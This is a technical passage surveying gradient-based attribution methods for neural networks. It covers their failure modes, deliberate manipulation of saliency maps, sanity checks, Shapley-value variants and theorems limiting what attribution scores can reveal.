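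Nie and colleagues also compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for plain saliency than for guided backpropagation. In another test, they changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map barely changed. The panda test is weaker evidence than the test on 10,000 images, because a network could in principle use the same patch of fur for both labels. But a method that gives almost the same map for every class cannot show why the network chose one of them.

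### Adding one function to every logit

A classifier with several classes computes a score for each class, known as a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(fᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Many attribution methods explain a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that one can give the logits almost any gradient without changing the probabilities. The trick is to add the same function g(x) to every logit:

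Probability: exp(fᵢ + g)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g) · exp(fᵢ)/(exp(g) · Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)) = pᵢ

Gradient of the logit: ∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

Gradient of the log-probability: ∇(fᵢ + g) − Σⱼ pⱼ∇(fⱼ + g) = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

In the last line, ∇g cancels because the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a review classifier has the logit 2 · superb − 1.5 · dull for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and someone adds 5 · film to both. Saliency for the positive logit now ranks "film" first, with a score of 5, although the number of times "film" appears has no effect on the probability of either label.

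Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. They set g to ten times the total activation at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. They applied Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients to show which regions of the picture matter. The maps for the logits moved to the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the maps for the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added function, because the function does not affect the training loss. Lerma and Lucas expect the problem to extend to methods that use differences instead of gradients, including DeepLIFT. Completeness does not prevent the problem, because the scores add up to the change in the logit, which includes the change in g.

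Explaining the log-probability instead of the logit, as the third line of the derivation suggests, works against the shift. The altered maps correctly showed that the logit depended on the corner, but the logit alone does not determine the prediction. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution methods, including this kind of manipulation, to mathematical choices that users rarely see, and the choice of output is one example. The problem might also arise without deliberate manipulation. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) raises the possibility that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities near an input but very different logit gradients.

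Log-probability gradients also have weaknesses. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid ripple, ε · sin(mx), to the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct class. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10. This is less of a problem for Integrated Gradients, at least when the integral is exact, because the ripple's slopes mostly cancel along the path. Srinivas and Fleuret also note that log-probability gradients are close to zero when a network is very confident, so random noise from training can dominate them.

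If logit gradients can be almost anything, why do they usually look sensible? Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits of an ordinary classifier also roughly model what images of each class look like. The gradient would then highlight typical parts of a cat, whether or not the classifier uses them to tell cats from dogs. They tested this on small photographs in 100 classes by training networks whose logits fitted the images better or worse. A better fit gave clearer maps, which were also better at identifying pixels the network did not need. Maps from the better-fitting networks even identified a standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own maps did. This supports their explanation and suggests that a clear map may reflect the images more than the particular network.

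### Altering a model to display a chosen explanation

Adding g leaves the probabilities exactly as they were. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, allowed the predictions to change slightly and gained much more control over the maps. They continued training a finished network to minimise

total loss = classification error + λ · distance between the actual heatmap and the desired one

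In one experiment, they made VGG19 swap its explanations for elephants and fire engines. They built pictures containing both and trained the network so that its elephant map matched the original fire-engine map, and vice versa. They produced the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which, like DeepLIFT, passes scores backwards through the network. They counted a swap as successful if the new elephant map's Spearman correlation was at least 0.5 higher with the old fire-engine map than with the old elephant map, and applied the same rule to fire engines.

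On 200 new pictures, the swap succeeded 94.5% of the time for elephants and 95.0% for fire engines. It also worked on Grad-CAM 96.5% of the time, although the training had targeted only LRP. Accuracy across all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 72.4% to 71.3%. The swap worked less often on other networks, succeeding for about a third of the pictures on ResNet50 and none on DenseNet121.

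Nearly unchanged accuracy does not prove that the maps became unfaithful. The extra training might have changed how the network recognises elephants, and a different map would then be correct. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many such arguments assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is doubtful for large networks. Heo and colleagues therefore checked whether the reasoning had changed in a DenseNet121 that they had altered so that its map hid the most important pixels. Deleting pixels in the order of the original map hurt the original and altered networks almost equally. Deleting them in the order of the new map did less damage than deleting them at random. This is good evidence that the altered network still used the original regions and that its new map was wrong, though they did not report this check for the elephant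 swap.

Someone could misuse this kind of manipulation to hide bias. Heo and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, and LRP gave high scores to race and sex. They then altered the network so that its explanation concealed its reliance on both, while its accuracy stayed essentially the same. A regulator with only the altered network would see a more acceptable explanation of a model that might be just as biased.

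SmoothGrad's averaging gives some protection against manipulation. Heo and colleagues could fool it convincingly only by giving up around 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses). Their experiments do not show that ordinary training produces misleading maps, because the researchers deliberately trained the networks to produce them.

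### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for unfaithful methods without needing to know the correct map. They reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network learned should change the map, and they tested this in two ways.

In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the original maps. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest as trained. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It could reach over 95% accuracy on those images only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than chance. They compared its maps with those of a network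 trained on the true labels. They used a large network, Inception v3, on photographs for the weight test, and smaller networks on pictures of digits and clothing for both tests.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradient) | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays the same | Map changes but still highlights plausible parts |
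| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline remains, signs change | Outline remains, signs change |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that saliency and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation fails, as does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Nie and colleagues' theory predicts guided backpropagation's failure. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, points out that the failing methods had performed very well on other measures of quality.

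The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are harder to interpret. A bird remained recognisable in their maps after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. This happens because both methods multiply something by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by two sets of random numbers instead of gradients, and the image's structure still dominated the result. They say DeepLIFT also approximates such a product.

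With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives black background pixels a score of zero in any network, so the nonzero scores for a handwritten digit always lie on the digit. Some resemblance to the input is therefore correct, but it isn't evidence of what the network learned. Any such evidence is in the signs and relative sizes of the scores, which people are bad at judging from a picture.

An edge detector is a simpler example. It marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. An untrained network can also produce a saliency map that shows edges. In a network with a single random 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. Those units are all active or all inactive across a uniform region, but this changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map.

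The tests can rule a method out but cannot certify it. Grad-CAM passed both, and Heo and colleagues still made it show false explanations.

### Whether the choice of task explains the failures

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that guided backpropagation may have failed the weight test because of the pictures used. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the correct map for a random network may do the same. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly faithful. ImageNet photographs also often have one object in the centre.

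They express this as a problem of confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to test it, so it can hide the effect of the network on the map. Their solution was to design tasks for which trained and random networks ought to produce different maps:

- They removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which ones were incomplete.
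- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

In all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the second and third tasks, it also highlighted the correct object, such as the espresso rather than the baboon. On this evidence, it passes the weight test as well as plain saliency does.

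The objection refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the finding that the map barely depends on the class. In Nie and colleagues' theory, training can affect which patches of an image get through the filters, so a network that learns to ignore baboons may well filter them out. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whereas the 10,000-image test compared different classes within one network, so both results can be right. Yona and Greenfeld also judged their maps by eye, from examples, though this is safer than usual because they designed the tasks and knew which object mattered.

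They conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too easy to pass to show which of many methods is better. They do not defend methods that ignore the model. Their conclusion makes the test less useful for choosing a method, but it does not support judging maps by how they look, since the original problem was that a random network can produce a convincing map.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with standard methods of the time. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested many points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on explaining AI has the same problem. They cite cases where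 many families of methods, including attribution and several that examine a network's internal activity, produced plausible explanations of random networks.

Their own demonstration used BERT, a language model, with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. Several of the main patterns in its internal activity correlated significantly with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on the activity predicted the label better than chance. This is probably because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives. The experiment shows how information from the input can be mistaken for evidence of what the model has learned. The mistake with guided backpropagation is similar, although the experiment does not test attribution methods.

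Méloux and colleagues propose repeating every analysis on a random network with the same design, and accepting only findings that differ clearly from the random network's results. When they applied this test to classifiers trained on internal activity, it eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call the test "a very low bar". An explanation of a trained network could pass it and still be wrong. They think the underlying problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well, so researchers should say exactly what question an explanation answers and how uncertain the answer is.

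### Plausible attributions can still be faithful

An attribution can be both plausible and faithful, even though the two properties are separate. A classifier that learned to recognise praise from words such as "superb" should get such an attribution. People would be right to accept it, but wrong to treat its plausibility as proof that it is faithful. Plain saliency maps are noisier than guided backpropagation maps and more sensitive to the class, but neither noise nor clarity is a sign of faithfulness.

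Jacovi and Goldberg accept that heatmaps can sometimes be faithful. They criticise the habit of rejecting a method over one counterexample, since a determined critic can always find one. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. A method could then be too unreliable for question answering but good enough for film reviews.

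## The view that the methods answer different questions

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong if they measure different things. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂. If the person has put $10,000 into x₁ and $100 into x₂, an extra dollar is worth far more in x₂, but x₁ supplies $10,500 of the final capital and x₂ only $1,000. Saliency measures the value of an extra dollar in each investment, while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out, with a baseline of zero, all measure each investment's contribution to the total.

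On this view, most disagreement between attribution methods is harmless in the same way. Sarpong and Commey trace it to five choices: how to represent a missing feature, which baseline to use, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and how to pass credit back through the layers of a network. Methods that make different choices compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their rankings to match.

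### Two inputs that can replace each other

Even a model with three inputs can produce complete disagreement:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.2 · x₃

The input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). Either x₁ or x₂ is enough to add 1 to the output, and having both adds nothing more. x₃ adds 0.2 regardless of the others. The output is 1.2 on the input and 0 on the baseline.

- **Saliency:** At (1, 1, 1) the ReLU receives −1, so it is off and small changes to x₁ or x₂ do nothing. The slope for x₃ is 0.2.
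- **Leave-one-out:** With x₁ set to 0, x₂ keeps the output at 1.2, and the reverse is also true. Removing x₃ costs 0.2.
- **Integrated Gradients:** On the straight line from the baseline, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the ReLU switches off halfway. Their slopes are 1 and then 0, which average 0.5.
- **Shapley values:** Whichever of x₁ and x₂ comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each averages 0.5.
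- **DeepLIFT:** The ReLU's input falls by 2, from 1 to −1, and its output falls by 1. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, and x₁ and x₂ score 0.5 each.

Saliency and leave-one-out give (0, 0, 0.2), while the other methods give (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). Both sets of scores contain a tie, so we need the version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, called tau-b. With P pairs of features, of which T₁ are tied in one ranking and T₂ in the other,

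τ_b = (C − D)/√((P − T₁)(P − T₂)) = (0 − 2)/√((3 − 1)(3 − 1)) = −1

This is the lowest possible value, even though each method's calculation is correct. Leave-one-out shows that removing x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the output unchanged, but it doesn't show that removing both lowers the output by 1. The scores of 0.5 add up to that joint effect, but they are misleading about single removals, because removing x₁ lowers the output by 0 if x₂ is present and by 1 if it is absent.

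Saliency's zero comes from saturation, meaning the output has levelled off, while leave-one-out's zero comes from redundancy, meaning another input can make up for the one removed. Saturation can occur without redundancy, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' one-input function, where removing the only input lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Now suppose the model needs both x₁ and x₂, so that the first part of f becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

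| | Either x₁ or x₂ is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (0, 0, 0.2) | (1, 1, 0.2) |
| Leave-one-out | (0, 0, 0.2) | (1, 1, 0.2) |
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, DeepLIFT | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) |
| Cost of removing x₁ and x₂ together | 1 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT give the same attributions for these two models. Leave-one-out gives different ones, and its ranking matches theirs exactly in the second model. Whether the methods disagree therefore depends partly on how the model combines its inputs. Sarpong and Commey overstate their case when they write that disagreement between methods that make different choices "reflects the choices, not the model".

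Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested attribution methods on datasets built from logical rules of this kind. They distinguish the smallest set of inputs that settles the answer from the set of all inputs that carry relevant information. When either input is enough, x₁ and x₂ each form a smallest set alone, but the full set contains both. A list of scores does not show which of these sets it represents. In their experiments, every method sometimes failed to capture all the necessary information. They argue that giving each input a single score loses information about how inputs interact, and they recommend adding scores for pairs. In the example, subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when either input is enough and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when both are needed.

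### Redundant motifs in DNA

Researchers face the same problem with DNA. Transcription factors are proteins that help control genes by binding to short patterns in the sequence, called motifs. In *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*, Movva, Greenside and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict how strongly a stretch of 145 letters would activate a gene. The usual way to explain such a model is a form of leave-one-out that changes each letter to each of the three alternatives and records the largest fall in the prediction. This takes 435 runs of the network per sequence.

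Movva and colleagues used DeepLIFT instead, both because it takes less computation and because motifs can be redundant. Some sequences have two neighbouring motifs, only one of which needs to be present. An accurate model would predict the same activity after a mutation in either, so single mutations would make both look unimportant. DeepLIFT changes the whole sequence at once, from a shuffled baseline to the real letters, and can assign importance to both.

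Which result is better depends on what it is used for. A biologist who wants a list of the motifs the model has learned needs to see both. A geneticist who wants to know whether one mutation changes the predicted activity needs that mutation's effect, which may be close to zero even where DeepLIFT gives a high score.

Neither result directly measures what the DNA does in a cell. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, warn that attribution shows what a model is sensitive to, not where a transcription factor binds. This matters here because the network's predictions had a Spearman correlation of only 0.28 with measured activity, although repeated measurements correlated with each other at only 0.40.

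### Eight methods as linear approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give the view a mathematical form. They treat an attribution as a simple model g, usually linear, that imitates the complicated model f on inputs related to the one being explained:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z

Here x₀ is the original input, ξ is a random change to it, Z is the distribution of those changes, and ℓ measures how badly g imitates f. Han and colleagues proved that eight popular methods fit this description and differ only in Z and ℓ.

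| Method | Inputs on which g imitates f | What g imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with its sign | The original plus vanishingly small random noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The original plus larger random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | The original plus random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | The original, scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The original, scaled by every factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
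| Leave-one-out (occlusion) | The original with one feature set to zero | Changes in output |
| LIME | The original with random sets of features set to zero, weighted by closeness to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values | The same, with weights that produce Shapley values | Outputs |

No linear function matches the model everywhere in the three-input example. The scores (0, 0, 0.2) correspond to the linear function 1 + 0.2 · x₃, which is exactly right wherever x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 but predicts 1.2 for (0, 0, 1), where the model outputs 0.2. The scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) correspond to 0.5 · x₁ + 0.5 · x₂ + 0.2 · x₃, which is right at (0, 0, 1) but predicts 0.7 for (0, 1, 1), where the model outputs 1.2.

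Han and colleagues generalise this in what they call a no free lunch theorem. Suppose even the best linear model of f is wrong by d on some input. Then however well an attribution approximates f on one set of inputs, its largest error on some other set is at least d. The proof finds the input where the attribution's error is largest and builds a set of inputs that includes it. The theorem therefore rules out an attribution that works for every purpose, but it has little bearing on any particular purpose, because the input where the attribution fails may not matter for that purpose.

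Their experiments show that the conflict also arises with ordinary changes to the input. They trained a network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features and explained 100 of its predictions. They then altered the features each method ranked least important, which should barely affect the output if the ranking is good. When they set these features to zero, the five methods in the table that scale the input or set features to zero did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

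To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose that an attribution should exactly recover any model that is simple enough. On a linear model with continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test because they return the weights. The others fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. But this test favours methods that measure sensitivity over methods that measure contribution. In the investment example, a score of 10 for x₂ would pass and a score of $1,000 would fail, although x₂ does contribute $1,000. Ancona and colleagues regard the multiplication as what separates a contribution from a sensitivity.

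### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline can remove or create a disagreement between methods. If we change the baseline in the three-input example from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT all give (0, 0, 0.2), the same as saliency and leave-one-out. The new baseline already includes x₁ and gives an output of 1, so the scores explain only the increase from 1 to 1.2, which comes from x₃, rather than the whole increase from 0 to 1.2.

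Sarpong and Commey report that a zero baseline and an average baseline can give opposite signs to most features of the same input. They count this dependence on the baseline as a failure only when researchers omit the baseline or present their result as the only correct one. That seems right as a rule for reporting, but a stated baseline can still be a poor choice. Sarpong and Commey point out that the straight path from a zero baseline may run through inputs unlike any in the training data. Training did little to determine the model's slopes at those inputs, yet the slopes affect the scores.

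### Breaking or keeping correlations

Shapley values also differ in how they replace missing features. Conditional Shapley values keep the correlations in the data, while interventional ones break them. In Janzing and colleagues' example, x₂ duplicates x₁ but the model uses only x₁. Conditional values split the credit equally between the two inputs, and interventional values give it all to x₁. Changing x₂ cannot affect the model's output, unlike in the earlier example of redundancy, where the model responded to either input.

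Some researchers nevertheless want x₂ to receive credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and finds serious problems on both sides. Conditional values require a second model of how the features are related, while interventional values rely on inputs that may never occur.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the application. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health survey data on 25,535 people. They left out body mass index (BMI). Interventional values gave BMI no credit. Conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with features the model uses, and the credit for those features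 fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could therefore help expose a model that relies on substitutes for a sensitive feature such as race, although they note that simpler checks of correlation could also find the substitutes.

The conditional and interventional versions give the same values when the features are independent. Chen and colleagues consider f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where every feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Both versions give 1, 2 and 3 if the features are independent. If x₂ and x₃ are instead normally distributed with a correlation of 0.99, the conditional values become roughly 1, 2.5 and 2.5, while the interventional values do not change.

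They tested the two versions in two applications. In the first, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they replaced the values of up to ten features with their averages, in the order each version ranked them. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change in output from setting a feature to its average. It still illustrates what an applicant would lose by following the other ranking.

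In the second application, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. The lasso may have picked the wrong gene from a group, but conditional values share credit across the group, so the right gene can still get some. Interventional values also found more of the 40 when they replaced the lasso with a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes.

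Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for most uses in explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. Conditional values are useful for learning about the world through a model, but a high conditional value does not show that the model uses the feature.

### When the methods must agree

If methods disagree only because they answer different questions, they should agree whenever those questions have the same answer. On linear models, all the baseline-based methods agree when given the same baseline. Ancona and colleagues proved a similar result for some nonlinear networks. In a ReLU network without bias terms, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the same scores as gradient times input and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives these scores, because the network's gradient is constant along the line from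 zero to the input.

This agreement follows from algebra and is not evidence about the effect of removing a feature. For example, all four methods give x₁ a score of 2 for f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1). But removing x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the Shapley value of x₁ is 1.5. Seeing all four methods agree therefore gives a user no more reason to believe that removing x₁ lowers the output by 2 than seeing one of them would.

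Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions on the three-input example, but not in general. For f = x₁ · x₂² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, while Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3. Shapley values depend only on the outputs when each feature is fully present or fully absent. Integrated Gradients also depends on the slopes between the baseline and the input, which are steeper for the squared feature.

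DeepLIFT is harder to fit into the view. With a single layer of ReLUs, it matches Integrated Gradients exactly. With more layers, it multiplies the average slopes of successive layers, which is not the same as averaging the product of the slopes. Consider two ways to build a model of two word counts:

- **Network A:** ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)
- **Network B:** ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂)

The two networks give the same output for every pair of non-negative counts. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for A but 2 and −1 for B. In B, the input to the outer ReLU falls below zero between the baseline and (3, 1) before rising to 1. DeepLIFT does not reflect this dip because it compares only the values at the two ends, 0 and 1.

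Han and colleagues leave DeepLIFT out of their framework for this reason, since an approximation of f should not depend on how f is built. Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as unaffected by how a network is built, but networks A and B are a counterexample. Sarpong and Commey also state that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients coincide for small changes in the input, given certain kinds of layers. Most baselines are far from the input, so this result seldom applies in practice.

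DeepLIFT's scores therefore cannot answer a question that is only about the model's inputs and outputs. They can still approximate Integrated Gradients' scores, but then a difference between the two is an approximation error, and cannot be justified by saying that the methods answer different questions.

### Whether anyone has stated the question

Saying that two methods answer different questions excuses their disagreement only if each question can be stated without referring to the method, and in a form that would allow the scores to be wrong. Otherwise almost any method is correct for some question, such as "what number does this procedure produce?" Even guided backpropagation would be beyond criticism, though its maps barely depend on the class. Leave-one-out meets the condition easily, because its question is how far the output falls when one named feature is set to its baseline value.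 Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet it less directly, because their scores average over many changes and need not equal the effect of any one of them.

Schwenke and Atzmueller's datasets also included inputs that did not affect the correct answer. Many methods gave these inputs scores above zero, or scores that varied widely. Unless the networks had learned to respond to these inputs, it is hard to think of a sensible question that those scores would answer.

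Users seldom state a question when they choose a method. Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners chose between conflicting explanations by rules of thumb such as personal preference. Someone who chooses the more sensible-looking heatmap has returned to judging by plausibility. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report, including the exact output explained, the baseline and the treatment of missing features. They also suggest an order for investigating a disagreement:

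1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat missing features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it with more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if these checks do not explain it.

By this standard, many published comparisons reveal little, because the methods they compare, such as saliency and KernelSHAP, were never meant to match. The checks are useful for researchers, but a patient or loan applicant who receives a single heatmap cannot run them.

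Stating the question may not be enough either. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single explanation of one prediction provides no tangible information about a model unless we also know that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. In the three-input example, a model that ignores x₁ and x₂, f = 1 + 0.2 · x₃, has the same saliency and leave-one-out scores at (1, 1, 1) as the original, so a user cannot tell from those scores whether x₁ and x₂ are useless or interchangeable. The paper suggests that explanations would need to include more information. Here it would be enough to add that the zero scores for x₁ and x₂ hold only while x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.

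## The view that causal questions must be put to the model directly

Anyone who can run a model can change a feature and see what happens to the output. On this view, that is the only dependable way to learn what the feature does, because a feature can receive the same attribution score in models that respond to it in opposite ways. The main argument comes from Bilodeau and colleagues, who prove that a large family of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a given input.

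### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues start with what the user wants to know. A loan applicant may ask how income affects the predicted probability of default. This is a recourse question, because the answer could help the applicant get a better decision. A developer may ask whether an image classifier relies on a watermark, which is a question about spurious features. Both questions are about how the model behaves as feature j moves between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ, for a distance δ that the user chooses.

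Each question becomes a choice between two hypotheses. For recourse, the null hypothesis could be that the output falls as the feature rises, and the alternative that it rises. For spurious features, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant as the feature changes, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. A test uses only the attribution scores and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Its specificity is the probability of keeping a true null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting a false one.

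A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. A test that ignores the scores and rejects at random with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate both quantities for the models on which the test does worst.

### Four models of one feature

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness here means that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Linearity concerns models that are a sum of separate functions, one per feature: f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). For such a model, a linear method gives feature j the same score as it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. Together, the two properties leave only one possible score:

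φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − the average of fⱼ(x′ⱼ) over the baselines

This score depends only on the function's values at the input and at the baselines. Suppose there is one feature t, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: t | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B: 3t up to t = 0.5, then 2 − t | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C: 2t up to t = 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
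| D: 1 − t up to t = 0.5, then t | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

The feature has the same positive score in models A, B and C, but raising it raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Model D is identical to A above 0.5, yet the feature's score in D is zero. So a positive score does not show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature.

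Comparing methods would not reveal the difference between A, B and C. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and leave-one-out all give 1 for each of them, because all three methods reduce to f(1) − f(0) when there is only one feature. Their agreement gives no information about what happens at 1.2.

The bound follows quickly. Take any test of whether the output rises, and let p be the probability that it answers "rises" when it sees a score of 1. Its sensitivity cannot exceed p, because of model A, and its specificity cannot exceed 1 − p, because of model B. Therefore

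specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than the coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for every complete and linear method by constructing models that combine any behaviour near x with any score. With more features, the same trick works inside a sum: put A or B in the place of fⱼ and leave the other functions alone.

The proof assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions. Neural networks meet this condition easily, since Model B takes only two units, 3 · ReLU(t) − 4 · ReLU(t − 0.5). The proof also assumes that at least some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, so that the model's behaviour can change between the two. If the neighbourhood contained every baseline, the score would itself describe changes within it.

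The scores in the table still correctly measure the effect of returning the feature to its baseline, which lowers the output by 1 in A, B and C and leaves it unchanged in D. Defenders of the view that methods answer different questions can therefore accept the theorem. But an applicant considering a small rise in income is asking about the effect of that rise, and the theorem shows that the scores cannot be used to answer that question.

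### Whether DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP are included

The proof covers interventional SHAP but not conditional SHAP, which is not linear in the required sense when features are correlated. In Janzing and colleagues' example, conditional SHAP attributed part of the prediction to a feature the model did not use.

DeepLIFT is complete on most networks but not always linear, because its scores depend on how the network is built. Consider

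f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)

For non-negative inputs, the last two terms cancel, so the output is x₁. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, a linear method would give scores of 3 and 0, but DeepLIFT gives 3.5 and −0.5.

The proof, however, uses only models that are sums of one-feature functions, which can be built as networks with a separate branch of units for each feature and a final layer that adds the branches. In such a network, DeepLIFT's score for a feature depends only on that feature's branch, and completeness makes it equal to fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ). DeepSHAP averages this over the baselines, which gives the formula above. The theorem therefore covers both methods if the models under consideration include ReLU networks with separate branches. This is enough for a worst-case result, but it is less informative about ordinary networks, which mix the features from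 the first layer onwards.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients can answer questions about infinitesimal changes. At t = 1, the gradient correctly gives slopes of 1, −1 and 0 for models A, B and C, which Integrated Gradients cannot distinguish.

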